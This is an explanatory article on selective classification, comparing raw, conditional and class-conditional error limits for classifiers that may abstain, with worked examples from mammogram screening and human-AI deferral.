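# Limiting the overall error of a classifier that may abstain, and what very small error targets demand

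## What does a classifier that may abstain trade, and how are its errors counted?

Selective classification, also called classification with a reject option, is the branch of machine learning concerned with classifiers that may abstain. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to a class, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a scan, or one of ten digits for a handwritten mark. A selective classifier abstains on some inputs in order to make fewer errors, and those inputs usually go to a person or a further test.

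The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), characterised a recognition system by both how often it errs and how often it rejects. Abstaining also has a downside, but often a tolerable one. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of an additional medical test and a call that a spoken-dialogue system routes to a human representative.

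*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons a classifier might abstain. The input may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap in that region or the model is too simple to separate them, and more data of the same kind will not necessarily help. The input may also be novel, unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor breaks.

### Mammograms that a machine may clear

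Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a selective classifier on 114,229 screening mammograms from a single site. For 864 of them, pathology confirmed a breast cancer within twelve months. An open-source model, Mirai, gave every scan a risk score. The classifier cleared any scan that scored at or below a chosen cut-off, without a radiologist looking at it, and sent the rest to a radiologist as usual.

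In the study, a scan that the AI has "ruled out" is one it has answered with "no cancer". A "retained" scan is one on which it has abstained, since the system never answers "cancer".

With the cut-off at 0.20, the machine clears 85,220 scans, about three quarters of the radiologists' caseload, and 223 of those are from patients with cancer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 reduces the cleared scans to 41,127 and the missed cancers to 49. Bernstein and colleagues present the exercise as a method of counting and don't recommend either cut-off.

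### The parts of a selective classifier

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe three components of a classifier that may abstain. A classifier f gives a label f(x) to the input x. A confidence score g(x) indicates how far to trust that label. If g(x) is at or above a threshold τ, the system accepts the prediction and answers. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and abstains. (In the mammogram case, a low risk score counts as high confidence.) Developers usually choose τ on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training.

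Coverage, written c, is the share of all inputs that the system answers:

c = P(g(X) ≥ τ)

Here X is a random input, Y is its true label, and P is probability over all cases the system receives.

Behind the confidence score stands a quantity that nobody observes directly. The local error r(x) is the probability that even the best label for the input x is wrong:

r(x) = 1 − max over k of P(Y = k | X = x)

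If 97 of every 100 scans that look exactly like x come from healthy patients, the best label is "no cancer" and the local error r(x) is 3%. A confidence score is useful to the extent that it ranks inputs as their local error would.

### One set of mistakes, three error rates

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, answers 6,000 of them and gets 60 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
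| Answered | 5,940 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Declined | – | – | 4,000 |
| All inputs | | | 10,000 |

Coverage is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. There are two obvious ways to turn the 60 mistakes into a rate. The raw error is the probability that an input gets an answer and the answer is wrong, as a share of all inputs:

raw error = P(answered and f(X) ≠ Y) = 60 / 10,000 = 0.6%

The conditional error is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system gave one:

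conditional error = P(f(X) ≠ Y | answered) = 60 / 6,000 = 1%

The system is the same in both lines and only the denominator has changed. Coverage links the two:

raw error = conditional error × coverage

or, in the example, 0.6% = 1% × 60%. Raw error can therefore never exceed conditional error, and the gap widens as coverage falls. A raw error of 0.6% at a coverage of 10% would mean that 6% of the answers were wrong.

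The literature has several names for each rate. Traub and colleagues call raw error "generalized risk" and conditional error "selective risk", and they explain when each is informative. Conditional error is useful to a patient whose scan the system has already accepted and who wants to know how likely the result is to be wrong. Raw error applies before anyone knows whether the system will accept a case, and it is the chance that the case will end in a silent failure (a wrong answer that the system lets through).

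A system that declines everything has zero coverage and a raw error of zero, but its conditional error is undefined, because there are no answers to divide by. The definitions in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, therefore require coverage above zero. Because declining everything satisfies any limit on raw error, such a limit is weak on its own. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) treats it as already established in the field that a bound on risk needs a guarantee of coverage beside it.

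The third rate looks at one true class at a time. The class-conditional error for class k is the probability of a wrong answer among inputs that really belong to k:

class-conditional error for k = P(answered and f(X) ≠ k | Y = k)

Multiplying each class's error by the share of inputs in that class, and adding up, gives the raw error again. Rare classes therefore weigh little in it. The mammogram data give all three rates at several cut-offs, by simple division from the counts that Bernstein and colleagues publish:

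| Cut-off | Scans cleared | Cancers missed | Coverage | Raw error | Conditional error | Class-conditional error (cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 33,566 | 31 | 29.4% | 0.027% | 0.092% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 41,127 | 49 | 36.0% | 0.043% | 0.119% | 5.7% |
| 0.09 | 60,493 | 109 | 53.0% | 0.095% | 0.180% | 12.6% |
| 0.20 | 85,220 | 223 | 74.6% | 0.195% | 0.262% | 25.8% |

Suppose a clinic allows at most 0.1% errors and wants to clear as many scans as it can. The published cut-offs run in steps of 0.01. If the clinic means raw error, it can use a cut-off as high as 0.09 and clear 53% of scans. If it means conditional error, it has to stop at 0.04 and clears 29%. If it means class-conditional error among the cancers, no published cut-off that clears any scans meets the target. Even at 0.02, where the machine clears only a tenth of the caseload, it misses 3 of the 864 cancers, or 0.35%.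 An error target (the largest error rate allowed, written ε) therefore needs to specify which error it limits.

Medical papers often report the class-conditional rate under another name. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test catches, so in a system that may only clear scans or pass them on, one minus sensitivity is the class-conditional error for disease. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which machines that clear normal chest X-rays reach sensitivities above 99%. At those settings specificity, here the share of normal films that the machine manages to clear, falls to between 28% and 67%. The rest of the normal films go to a radiologist along with the abnormal ones. (In the United Kingdom every film still does, because the law requires a human to sign the report.)

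None of the three rates includes the mistakes people make on the inputs the machine passes to them. In the mammogram records, the radiologists read every scan and missed 148 cancers. At the 0.20 cut-off, the machine misses 223 cancers, including 82 of those 148. The other 66 are among the scans it passes on. If the radiologists read those scans exactly as well as before, they miss those 66 again, and the combined total is 289. At 0.05 the combined total is 178. Bernstein and colleagues also model a more hopeful case in which radiologists with fewer scans to read catch 30% of the cancers they used to miss among them. At 0.05 that would make up for the machine's additional misses, though the 30% is purely hypothetical. Limiting the classifier's error limits only part of the total error, so the clinic would also have to count the cancers that machine and radiologists miss together.

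### Three ways to pose the problem

A designer generally cannot minimize errors and maximize coverage at the same time, so they have to specify how to trade one for the other. There are three standard ways to do this, stated here in terms of raw error.

The error-constrained form fixes an error target and asks for as many answers as possible:

maximise c subject to raw error ≤ ε

The clinic with its 0.1% rule was solving this problem. The coverage-constrained form fixes the least coverage that is acceptable, c₀, and asks for as few errors as possible:

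minimise raw error subject to c ≥ c₀

A clinic that had to take at least 70% of scans off its radiologists' hands would, on the same data, set the cut-off at 0.17 and accept 202 missed cancers, a raw error of 0.18%. The remaining form, which is Chow's, sets no limit on either quantity. It puts a fixed price d on each rejection, counts a wrong answer as costing 1, and minimises the total:

minimise raw error + d × (1 − c)

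Moving the mammogram cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 saves 44,093 readings and misses 174 more cancers, about one for every 253 readings saved. The move is worthwhile only if the clinic values a saved reading at more than 1/253 of a missed cancer. Few clinics would want to state such a value, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a related reason to avoid the formulation that requires one: errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units, with no obvious way to convert between them.

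Franc and colleagues state the error-constrained and coverage-constrained forms with conditional error instead of raw error. They prove that all three forms lead to the same kind of strategy, Chow's threshold rule, which picks the best available label and accepts it wherever the local error is below a cut-off. Where the local error equals the cut-off, the strategy may choose at random whether to accept. The forms differ in where the cut-off falls.

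The choice between raw and conditional error affects which inputs the system answers in the error-constrained form of the problem, as with the clinic's 53% and 29%. It makes no difference in the coverage-constrained form, because at a fixed coverage the two rates are constant multiples of each other, so minimising one also minimises the other.

Conditional error is the more familiar measure. Traub and colleagues note that evaluations commonly report selective risk at a given coverage, and recent work on language models also uses conditional error. *Knowing When Not to Answer* minimises it subject to a coverage constraint. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also counts risk among answered queries only, but constrains that risk instead of coverage. Its task is to find the threshold that keeps risk within a limit while the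 model answers as many queries as possible.

### The case for limiting raw error, as its proponents first put it

Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, choose differently. They drop the separate confidence score and describe a selective classifier by its decision regions: S₁ is the set of inputs that it labels as class 1, S₂ the set that it labels as class 2, and so on. The regions do not overlap, and whatever lies outside all of them the system rejects. An error occurs when an input falls in some region Sₖ and its true class is not k. They maximise the total probability of the regions while keeping the probability of an error, over all inputs, at or below ε. This is the error-constrained form with a limit on raw error. (Their training method, one-sided prediction, looks for each class separately for the largest set of inputs that contains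 few members of other classes.)

They constrain raw error because this is simple and "natural", in that it directly controls the standard error metric. When a classifier answers every input, its raw error is its ordinary error rate, so a limit on raw error lets selective and ordinary classifiers be compared on the same scale. They fix the error and maximise coverage, rather than the reverse, because they are interested in abstention as a way to reach very small error rates. In areas such as healthcare and security, they write, the required rates are lower even than the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error any classifier could reach if it had to answer every input. A classifier can therefore meet such a target only by abstaining on some inputs.

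These reasons support a starting point more than they count against the alternatives, and Gangrade and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that they had to pick one form for brevity, and that most of their development carries over to conditional or class-conditional limits with minimal changes. They also report that their method works when coverage is fixed, and they allow that the coverage-constrained form may suit some settings better. They call the decision between the two in practice "ultimately a problem specific choice".

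## How does an error limit decide which inputs are answered?

Suppose a designer knows the local error r(x) of every input. This assumption separates the effect of the error limit from the effect of imperfect data. In practice nobody knows r(x), and choosing a threshold from labelled cases has its own difficulties.

The label is the easy part. Whenever the system answers, it should give the most probable class, since any other label adds errors without adding coverage. Franc and colleagues prove this for conditional limits, and note that the labels of rejected inputs can be anything, because they never count. That leaves the choice of which inputs to accept. Write a(x) = 1 if the system accepts x and a(x) = 0 if it rejects x. Then

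coverage = E[a(X)]

raw error = E[r(X) a(X)]

where E is the average over all inputs.

### Accepting the safest inputs first

Take an invented stream of inputs that falls into four groups, with the same local error throughout each group.

| Group | Share of inputs | Local error r(x) | Raw error from answering the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1.00% |
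| D | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |

Under a raw limit of ε = 1%, wrong answers can make up at most 1% of all inputs, and the designer wants as much coverage as possible within that limit. A thousand answers produce one error in group A and 300 in group D, so the sensible order is to answer the groups with the lowest error rates first: A, B, C, D. Answering all of groups A and B produces errors on 0.34% of all inputs. The remaining 0.66 percentage points leave room to answer 66% of group C, which adds 13.2% of all inputs and brings coverage to 83.2%.

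This is a fractional knapsack problem. The solution is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the items that give the most value per unit of weight, cutting the last item to fit. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses the same equivalence to select a fixed share of cases with the highest possible average score, and credits this greedy solution to Dantzig in 1957.

A short proof covers any distribution of inputs. Let a* be the rule that accepts every input with local error below a cut-off t and rejects every input above it, with t set so that the raw error is exactly ε. Let a be any other rule whose raw error is at most ε. At every input x,

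(a*(x) − a(x)) × (t − r(x)) ≥ 0

because a* takes its highest possible value, 1, wherever t − r(x) is positive, and its lowest, 0, wherever t − r(x) is negative. Averaging over all inputs and rearranging gives

t × (coverage of a* − coverage of a) ≥ raw error of a* − raw error of a ≥ 0

The last step holds because a* uses the whole allowance and a cannot use more. No rival rule therefore covers more than a*. (If ε is at least as large as the error rate with every input answered, the system needs no cut-off and can accept everything.)

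*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another, to selective classification. The two hypotheses are "this prediction is correct" and "this prediction is wrong". The best rule is then to accept x when the likelihood ratio is high, meaning that x is much more typical of the classifier's correct predictions than of its wrong ones. Up to a constant factor, that ratio is (1 − r(x)) / r(x), where r(x) is the local error. The ratio falls as r(x) rises, so a cut-off on the ratio is equivalent to a cut-off on local error.

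Heng and Soh add that any increasing transformation of the ratio gives the same accepted set. A confidence score that puts inputs in the right order is therefore enough to decide correctly which ones to accept, even if its values are badly wrong as probabilities. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score.

The argument also holds when some answers are worth more than others. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, let the user attach a reward to each answer as well as a risk, and derive a Neyman–Pearson-type rule for that setting too. The knapsack items now differ in value, so the designer ranks inputs by expected risk per unit of expected reward.

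### The same order under a conditional limit

A conditional limit says that raw error divided by coverage must be at most ε. Multiplying both sides by coverage and collecting terms turns it into

E[(r(X) − ε) a(X)] ≤ 0

An input with local error below ε now contributes a negative amount, so accepting it lets the designer also accept some inputs with local error above ε. In the invented stream with ε = 1%, accepting group A contributes −0.9% × 40% = −0.36 of a percentage point. Group B has a local error of exactly 1%, so it contributes nothing. Accepting all of group C would add 4% × 20% = 0.8 of a point, so the designer can accept only 45% of it. Coverage is 79%, and 0.79% of all inputs get a wrong answer, which is 1% of the answers.

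The order is the same as before. The proof carries over with t − ε in place of t on the left-hand side, as long as some inputs have local error below ε and the limit forces the system to reject something. Franc and colleagues describe the solution as the longest run of inputs, sorted by local error, whose average error stays within the target. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection rule to be optimal, so no rule of a different form can do better.

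Tadeusz Pietraszek posed the problem with a conditional limit in 2005, but Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, date the first description of its optimal strategy to 2019. They handle the awkward ratio in the constraint by fixing coverage at the highest value the conditional limit allows. This leaves the coverage-constrained form, which has a threshold solution.

In the example, the last inputs accepted have a local error of 5%, although the conditional limit is 1%. The limit applies to the average error across all answered inputs, so very safe answers can offset riskier ones. A designer who wanted every answer to have at most a 1% chance of being wrong could accept only groups A and B, which would give 70% coverage and an error of about 0.5% among the answers.

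Both kinds of error limit can be drawn as lines on a graph of raw error against coverage. As the cut-off t rises from zero, the threshold rules trace a single curve, the frontier, and no other rule falls below it. A raw limit is a horizontal line at height ε, while a conditional limit is a line that slopes up from the origin and reaches height ε at full coverage. The best system under either limit is where the frontier crosses the line. Since the sloping line is never above the horizontal one, a conditional limit is at least as strict as a raw limit with the same ε, and the two agree only if the system can answer everything.

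The graph also shows how to convert between the two limits. If a raw limit of ε leads to coverage c, a conditional limit of ε/c leads to the same system. In the four-group example, the raw limit of 1% is equivalent to a conditional limit of 1.2%. To convert between them, though, the designer has to know c, which depends on the data.

A single cut-off on r(x) is not enough when each class has its own error limit. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) treats two classes, with a separate limit on the error of each among the answered inputs. Under its optimal rule, the system gives one label when the likelihood ratio between the classes is above an upper cut-off, gives the other when it is below a lower cut-off, and abstains in between. The cut-offs need not be symmetrical, so the system may accept a 3% risk of error when it answers "healthy" and a 10% risk when it answers "ill".

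### When many inputs share the same local error

Both solutions above accept part of group C and reject the rest, although every member of the group has the same local error. Nothing in r(x) says which members to take. The textbook answer is to draw lots. Under the raw limit the system accepts each input at the cut-off with probability

(ε − raw error from inputs below the cut-off) / (raw error from answering every input at the cut-off)

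which is 0.66 / 1.00 = 66% here. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that, for arbitrary distributions, an optimal rule needs this kind of randomisation when the limit is on how often the system may abstain. If local error varies continuously, so that no sizeable group shares one value, a plain threshold is enough. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, had already set the task of minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, and his solution covers the continuous case.

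Large ties are easy to construct. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses test data made by scattering each class evenly over a rectangle and letting the rectangles overlap. Where two equally dense classes overlap, every point has a local error of exactly 50%, so they all tie. A designer who dislikes choosing at random between identical patients can reject the whole tied group, which reduces coverage somewhat.

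### What one more answer costs

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* adds a relation between raw error and the reject rate R, which is 1 − c. It follows quickly from two integrals that Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote down in the same year. Put in terms of local error, with h(s) for the density of inputs whose local error is s, they are

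R(t) = ∫ h(s) ds, for s from t to 1

raw error(t) = ∫ s h(s) ds, for s from 0 to t

Raising the cut-off by a small amount dt lowers the reject rate by h(t) dt and raises the raw error by t h(t) dt. Dividing one change by the other gives

d(raw error) / dR = −t

The slope of raw error against the reject rate is minus the threshold, so the threshold is the average number of errors added by one more answer. With the threshold at 5%, each further answer adds a twentieth of an error on average, so avoiding one more mistake means giving up 20 answers. At 0.1%, it takes 1,000 rejections. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply Chow's framework to telling quantum states apart and likewise conclude that rejection reduces error most at the start and becomes less effective as the desired error falls.

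The threshold also connects the error limit to Chow's version of the problem, in which each rejection carries a penalty d and the best rule rejects whenever the local error exceeds d. A clinic that sets an error limit therefore also implicitly sets a value on each saved reading, and that value equals the threshold.

The mammogram counts from the previous section show that each further error avoided requires abstaining on more mammograms, although the counts use a real model's risk score in place of r(x) and the steps are coarse.

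| Change in cut-off | Extra scans cleared | Extra cancers missed | Cancers among the extra scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| From clearing nothing to 0.04 | 33,566 | 31 | 0.09% |
| From 0.04 to 0.05 | 7,561 | 18 | 0.24% |
| From 0.05 to 0.09 | 19,366 | 60 | 0.31% |
| From 0.09 to 0.20 | 24,727 | 114 | 0.46% |

At the 0.20 cut-off, the conditional error is 0.26%, but the last batch of scans let through has a miss rate of 0.46%, or one missed cancer in every 217 scans. A clinic deciding whether to raise the cut-off that far should look at the last batch's miss rate, because the conditional error averages the new scans with tens of thousands of safer ones.

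Chow also used this relation to show that the error rate can be calculated without any labelled cases, from how the reject rate changes with the threshold. Adding up the slope from zero to t gives the raw error. This works only if the thresholds apply to the true r(x). When the estimated probabilities are wrong, the calculation fails, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule may no longer give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this rule performed better on remote-sensing images.

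### How far apart the two limits can be

Coverage on the four-group stream differed only slightly between the two limits, at 83% and 79%. The difference is much larger in an example from Gangrade and colleagues. The input X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and when X = x, the probability of class 1 is x. The class is almost certain for inputs near 0 or 1 and close to a coin toss for inputs near the middle. The best label is class 1 when x is above one half, and the local error is the smaller of x and 1 − x.

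A cut-off at t accepts the inputs within t of either end. This gives

coverage = 2t

raw error = t²

conditional error = t²/2t = t/2

When the cut-off t is one half, the system answers every input and is wrong a quarter of the time, which is the Bayes risk. For any target ε below that, a raw limit gives t² = ε, so the cut-off is √ε, coverage is 2√ε, and the share of answers that are wrong is √ε/2. A conditional limit gives t/2 = ε, so the cut-off is 2ε and coverage is only 4ε.

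| Target ε | Coverage under a raw limit | Share of those answers that are wrong | Coverage under a conditional limit | Ratio of coverages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 15.8% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 50 |

At a target of 1%, the raw limit allows five times as many answers as the conditional limit, and the share of answers that are wrong is also five times as large. Both ratios equal 1/(2√ε) at a target of ε, so they grow without bound as the target shrinks. At 0.01%, the raw limit lets the system answer one input in 50, with one answer in 200 wrong, while the conditional limit lets it answer only one input in 2,500. Bai and Jin note that, in general, a procedure can satisfy a raw limit while answering few but comparatively risky cases. Here, at a raw limit of 1%, the riskiest accepted inputs have a local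 error of 10%.

Now change the data. Let half the inputs have no noise at all, so that r(x) = 0, and let the other half have r(x) = 20%. Under a raw limit of 1%, the clean half costs nothing and the allowance pays for a further 1%/20% = 5% of inputs. Coverage is 55%, and 1.8% of answers are wrong. Under a conditional limit of 1%, the system can accept a share y of noisy inputs as long as

0.20 × y ≤ 0.01 × (0.5 + y)

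which gives y = 2.6% and coverage of about 52.6%. At a target of 0.1% the two coverages are 50.5% and 50.25%. Shrinking the target brings them together, because nearly all of the coverage comes from inputs that are free under either limit.

The clean inputs also limit the conditional error. If a share q of the inputs has no noise, coverage under a raw limit of ε is always at least q, so at most a share ε/q of the answers can be wrong. If half the inputs are clean, this share is at most 2ε.

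The two examples differ in how many inputs have r(x) close to 0. Suppose that, for small t, the share of inputs with local error below t is proportional to t^α, so a larger α means fewer nearly noise-free inputs. The same calculation as before gives coverage proportional to ε^(α/(α+1)) under a raw limit and to ε^α under a conditional limit. The ratio of raw to conditional coverage therefore grows like ε^(−α²/(α+1)) as ε shrinks. Gangrade and colleagues' example has α = 1, and cutting the target a hundredfold multiplies the ratio by 10. The same cut multiplies it by about 2 when α = 1/2 and by more than 460 when α = 2. The choice between raw and conditional error therefore matters most when little of the data is nearly noise-free.

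In the extreme case, no input has a local error below the target. If every input has a local error of 5%, the system cannot answer anything under a conditional limit of 1%. Under a raw limit of 1%, it can answer a randomly chosen fifth of the inputs and get one answer in twenty wrong.

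## Why limit the raw error?

A raw limit of 1% offers little reassurance to a patient who receives one of those answers, which has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. The limit makes more sense for whoever is responsible for all the inputs, both answered and declined. Gangrade and colleagues cite its simplicity. Other arguments for it concern the number of wrong answers, how errors combine, the effect of raising the threshold, and the comparison of systems across many thresholds.

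### A cap on the number of wrong answers

A system that receives a million inputs a day under a raw limit of 0.1% gives at most 1,000 wrong answers a day on average, whether it answers 900,000 of the inputs or 50,000. An operator that knows how many mistakes it can tolerate each day can divide that number by the number of daily inputs to set the error target.

A conditional limit of 0.1% also keeps the count at or below 1,000, because raw error never exceeds conditional error. It may keep the count far lower, but only by allowing far fewer answers. In the previous section's example, where the input is uniform between 0 and 1, a conditional limit of 0.1% allows about 4,000 answers a day, of which 4 are wrong. A raw limit of 0.1% allows about 63,000, of which 1,000 are wrong. An operator that can cope with 1,000 mistakes would give up 59,000 answers under the conditional limit for safety it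 didn't need. A conditional limit of 1.6% would be equivalent to the raw limit, but the operator could set it only if it knew the coverage.

The argument therefore works for an operator whose tolerance is a number of mistakes. The cap also limits only the average count. If errors are independent, the daily count will usually fall within about 60 of its mean, but a faulty scanner could produce hundreds of mistakes in one afternoon. The cap also grows with traffic, so the operator has to reset the target when the volume changes. If another million inputs a day arrive and the system declines all of them, the same 0.1% permits 2,000 wrong answers among the original million.

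A scoring rule for language models counts errors over all inputs in the same way. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level that the examiner announces beforehand. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, analyses this rule, whose average shortfall from a perfect score is

shortfall = (1 − c) + raw error / (1 − t)

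At t = 0.9, a wrong answer carries the same penalty as ten abstentions. Dividing the formula by 10 gives Chow's version of the problem, with a penalty of 0.1 for each abstention.

Jiang also shows that when the training labels contain no noise, a learner gains nothing from being allowed to abstain for t up to one half. At t = 0.9, abstention can reduce the worst-case shortfall by at most a factor of five, and the reduction depends on the kind of rule the learner is trying to find. It keeps growing in proportion to the penalty if the rule is a single cut-off on a line, but stays roughly constant once there is plenty of data if the rule is an interval.

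### Errors that add up

Raw errors from different parts of a system have the same denominator, so a designer can add them. The simplest case is a classifier with several labels, where Gangrade and colleagues split the error into one part for each label, such as wrong answers of "0" or wrong answers of "1". The designer can divide the target among the labels in any way, as long as the parts sum to no more than ε. A digit reader with a raw limit of 0.1% could allow 0.03% for wrong answers of "7" and share the other 0.07% among the other nine digits.

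Learning theory uses the same property. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour introduced fully reliable learning, in which a classifier may answer "?". *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) requires the learner, with high probability, to produce a classifier that has a raw error of at most ε and answers "?" at most ε more often than the best error-free classifier built from a given class of rules.

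One way to meet both conditions is to train two classifiers, one that makes almost no false positives and one that makes almost no false negatives, and to answer only when they agree. The pair is then wrong only when the first classifier makes a false positive or the second makes a false negative, so its raw error is at most the sum of those two rates, both measured as shares of all inputs. Kanade and Thaler use this method to learn majority votes over n yes-or-no features. Their algorithm's running time grows roughly like 2 to the power √n, while every algorithm they knew of for the corresponding task without abstention took time exponential in n.

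Raw errors also add up when one model passes its rejected inputs to another. Suppose the first model answers 60% of inputs and gets 1% of those answers wrong, and the second answers half of the rest and gets 4% wrong. Their raw errors are 0.6% and 0.8% of all inputs, so the system's raw error is 1.4%. The system's conditional error is instead the average of the models' conditional errors, 1% and 4%, weighted by how many inputs each model answers, which comes to 1.75%.

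That average can be an advantage, though. If each model meets a conditional limit of 1%, the system meets it too, whereas two models that each use a raw allowance of 1% reach 2% together. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to place a conditional limit of ε on a two-model system as a whole. It counts each wrong answer as 1 − ε and each right answer as −ε, and requires the average over all inputs to be zero or less. Once ε is fixed, these amounts add up across models just as raw errors do, so a conditional limit can largely match the convenience of raw error.

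### What happens after a handover

The addition matters most when declined inputs go to a person. The total error of the classifier and the expert together is

total error = raw error + (1 − c) × expert's error on the rejected inputs

With 80% coverage, a raw error of 0.2% and an expert who is wrong on 2% of the cases they receive, this gives

0.2% + 20% × 2% = 0.6%

The expert now makes two thirds of the mistakes. A designer who knew only the conditional error, 0.25%, would have to multiply it by the coverage before adding the expert's contribution. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that removing the expert's term turns the problem back into Chow's, which has no term for how well someone handles the deferred cases.

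The formula supports raw error as the right quantity to add, but it is also a reason not to make the raw limit as small as possible. The previous section showed that one more rejection at threshold t removes t errors on average. The rejection also adds errors at the expert's error rate on such cases, so once t is below that rate, each further rejection increases the total error. The table applies this to the four-group stream from the previous section, with an expert who is wrong on 2% of the cases in every group.

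| Groups the classifier answers | Coverage | Raw error | Expert's errors, as a share of all inputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| A | 40% | 0.04% | 1.20% | 1.24% |
| A and B | 70% | 0.34% | 0.60% | 0.94% |
| A, B and C | 90% | 1.34% | 0.20% | 1.54% |
| All | 100% | 4.34% | 0% | 4.34% |

The total is lowest when the classifier answers groups A and B, where its local error is below 2%. A raw limit of 0.1% would force it to decline most of group B, and the total would rise from 0.94% to about 1.18%. A clinic that cares about missed diagnoses from any source should prefer a looser limit.

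The expert's 2% error rate in the worked example is also optimistic if it comes from their ordinary caseload. Suppose the expert is wrong on 2% of all cases, but on 8% of the hardest fifth and only 0.5% of the rest. If the classifier passes that fifth to the expert, the total error is 0.2% + 20% × 8% = 1.8%. The classifier then cuts errors from 2% to only 1.8%, rather than to the 0.6% in the first calculation, because it has taken over cases the expert was already handling well.

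Several studies suggest that people do worse on the cases a classifier defers to them. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), people were least accurate on deferred cases when the deferral method behaved like a selective classifier and ignored what the human was good at. Participants in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) also generally did worse on deferred examples.

An extreme case comes from *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), in which a model judging statements about non-disclosure agreements mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test cases. The researchers imagined a perfect deferral rule that sent exactly those cases to experts, and assumed that the experts would score 34.2% on them (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall). The model and experts together would then score 92.6%, and all the remaining errors would be in the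 cases the experts handled. This probably overstates the problem, since the researchers suspected that some of the reference labels on these hard cases were wrong. They estimated that deferral would still cut expert time from 123 hours to 14.

A designer can avoid using the expert's average by looking up what experts decided on the very cases the machine would reject. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, did this with German mammograms. Their simulated system decided the scans on which the AI was confident and used the radiologist's original verdict on the rest. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, catching 84.6% of cancers against 87.2%. The combination nevertheless caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist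 alone, and specificity rose by 1.0 point. The AI had taken over scans on which it was the better reader. (All the cancers in the data were ones that screening had found, so the percentages leave out cancers that everyone missed.)

Radiologists' past verdicts reflect how hard the cases are, but the radiologists gave them while reading every scan without an AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people behave the same way after a handover. On past labels, individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate at spotting animals in wildlife-camera photographs, and the AI was 97.2% accurate. The researchers then showed participants 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, and varied the information they gave about the AI. Participants did significantly better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

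In medicine, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding a model's inaccurate predictions from clinicians made over-reliance on the AI less harmful overall but increased false negatives. The expert's error in the formula therefore depends partly on how the handover is designed, and a clinic would have to measure it with the system in place.

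### Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer

Raising the threshold turns some answers into abstentions and changes nothing else. Since this cannot create a wrong answer, raw error either falls or stays the same. This holds for each input separately, so it also holds for every subgroup.

Conditional error, by contrast, can rise when the threshold rises. The system from the first section answers 6,000 of 10,000 inputs and gets 60 wrong. Suppose a higher threshold removes 1,000 answers, of which 5 were wrong. Raw error falls from 0.60% to 0.55%, but conditional error rises from 1% to 1.1%, because 55 of the remaining 5,000 answers are wrong. This happens whenever the removed answers were more accurate than the average answer. It cannot happen across the whole population if the confidence score ranks inputs by their true local error, but real scores are imperfect, and even a good one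 can rank inputs badly within a particular group.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) show the difference in language models in *Pause and Reflect*. Their system samples 16 chains of reasoning for each question, takes a weighted vote on the answer, and abstains if the winning share is below a threshold. Their guarantee limits the raw error, which they call the confident-error rate, however poor the weights are. But abstaining makes the remaining answers more accurate only if right answers are more likely to pass the threshold than wrong ones.

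On difficult competition problems, one model was right 53.4% of the time when it answered everything. Under a raw limit of 5%, it answered 45% of the problems and was right on 90.2% of those. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well, and abstaining improved accuracy only slightly.

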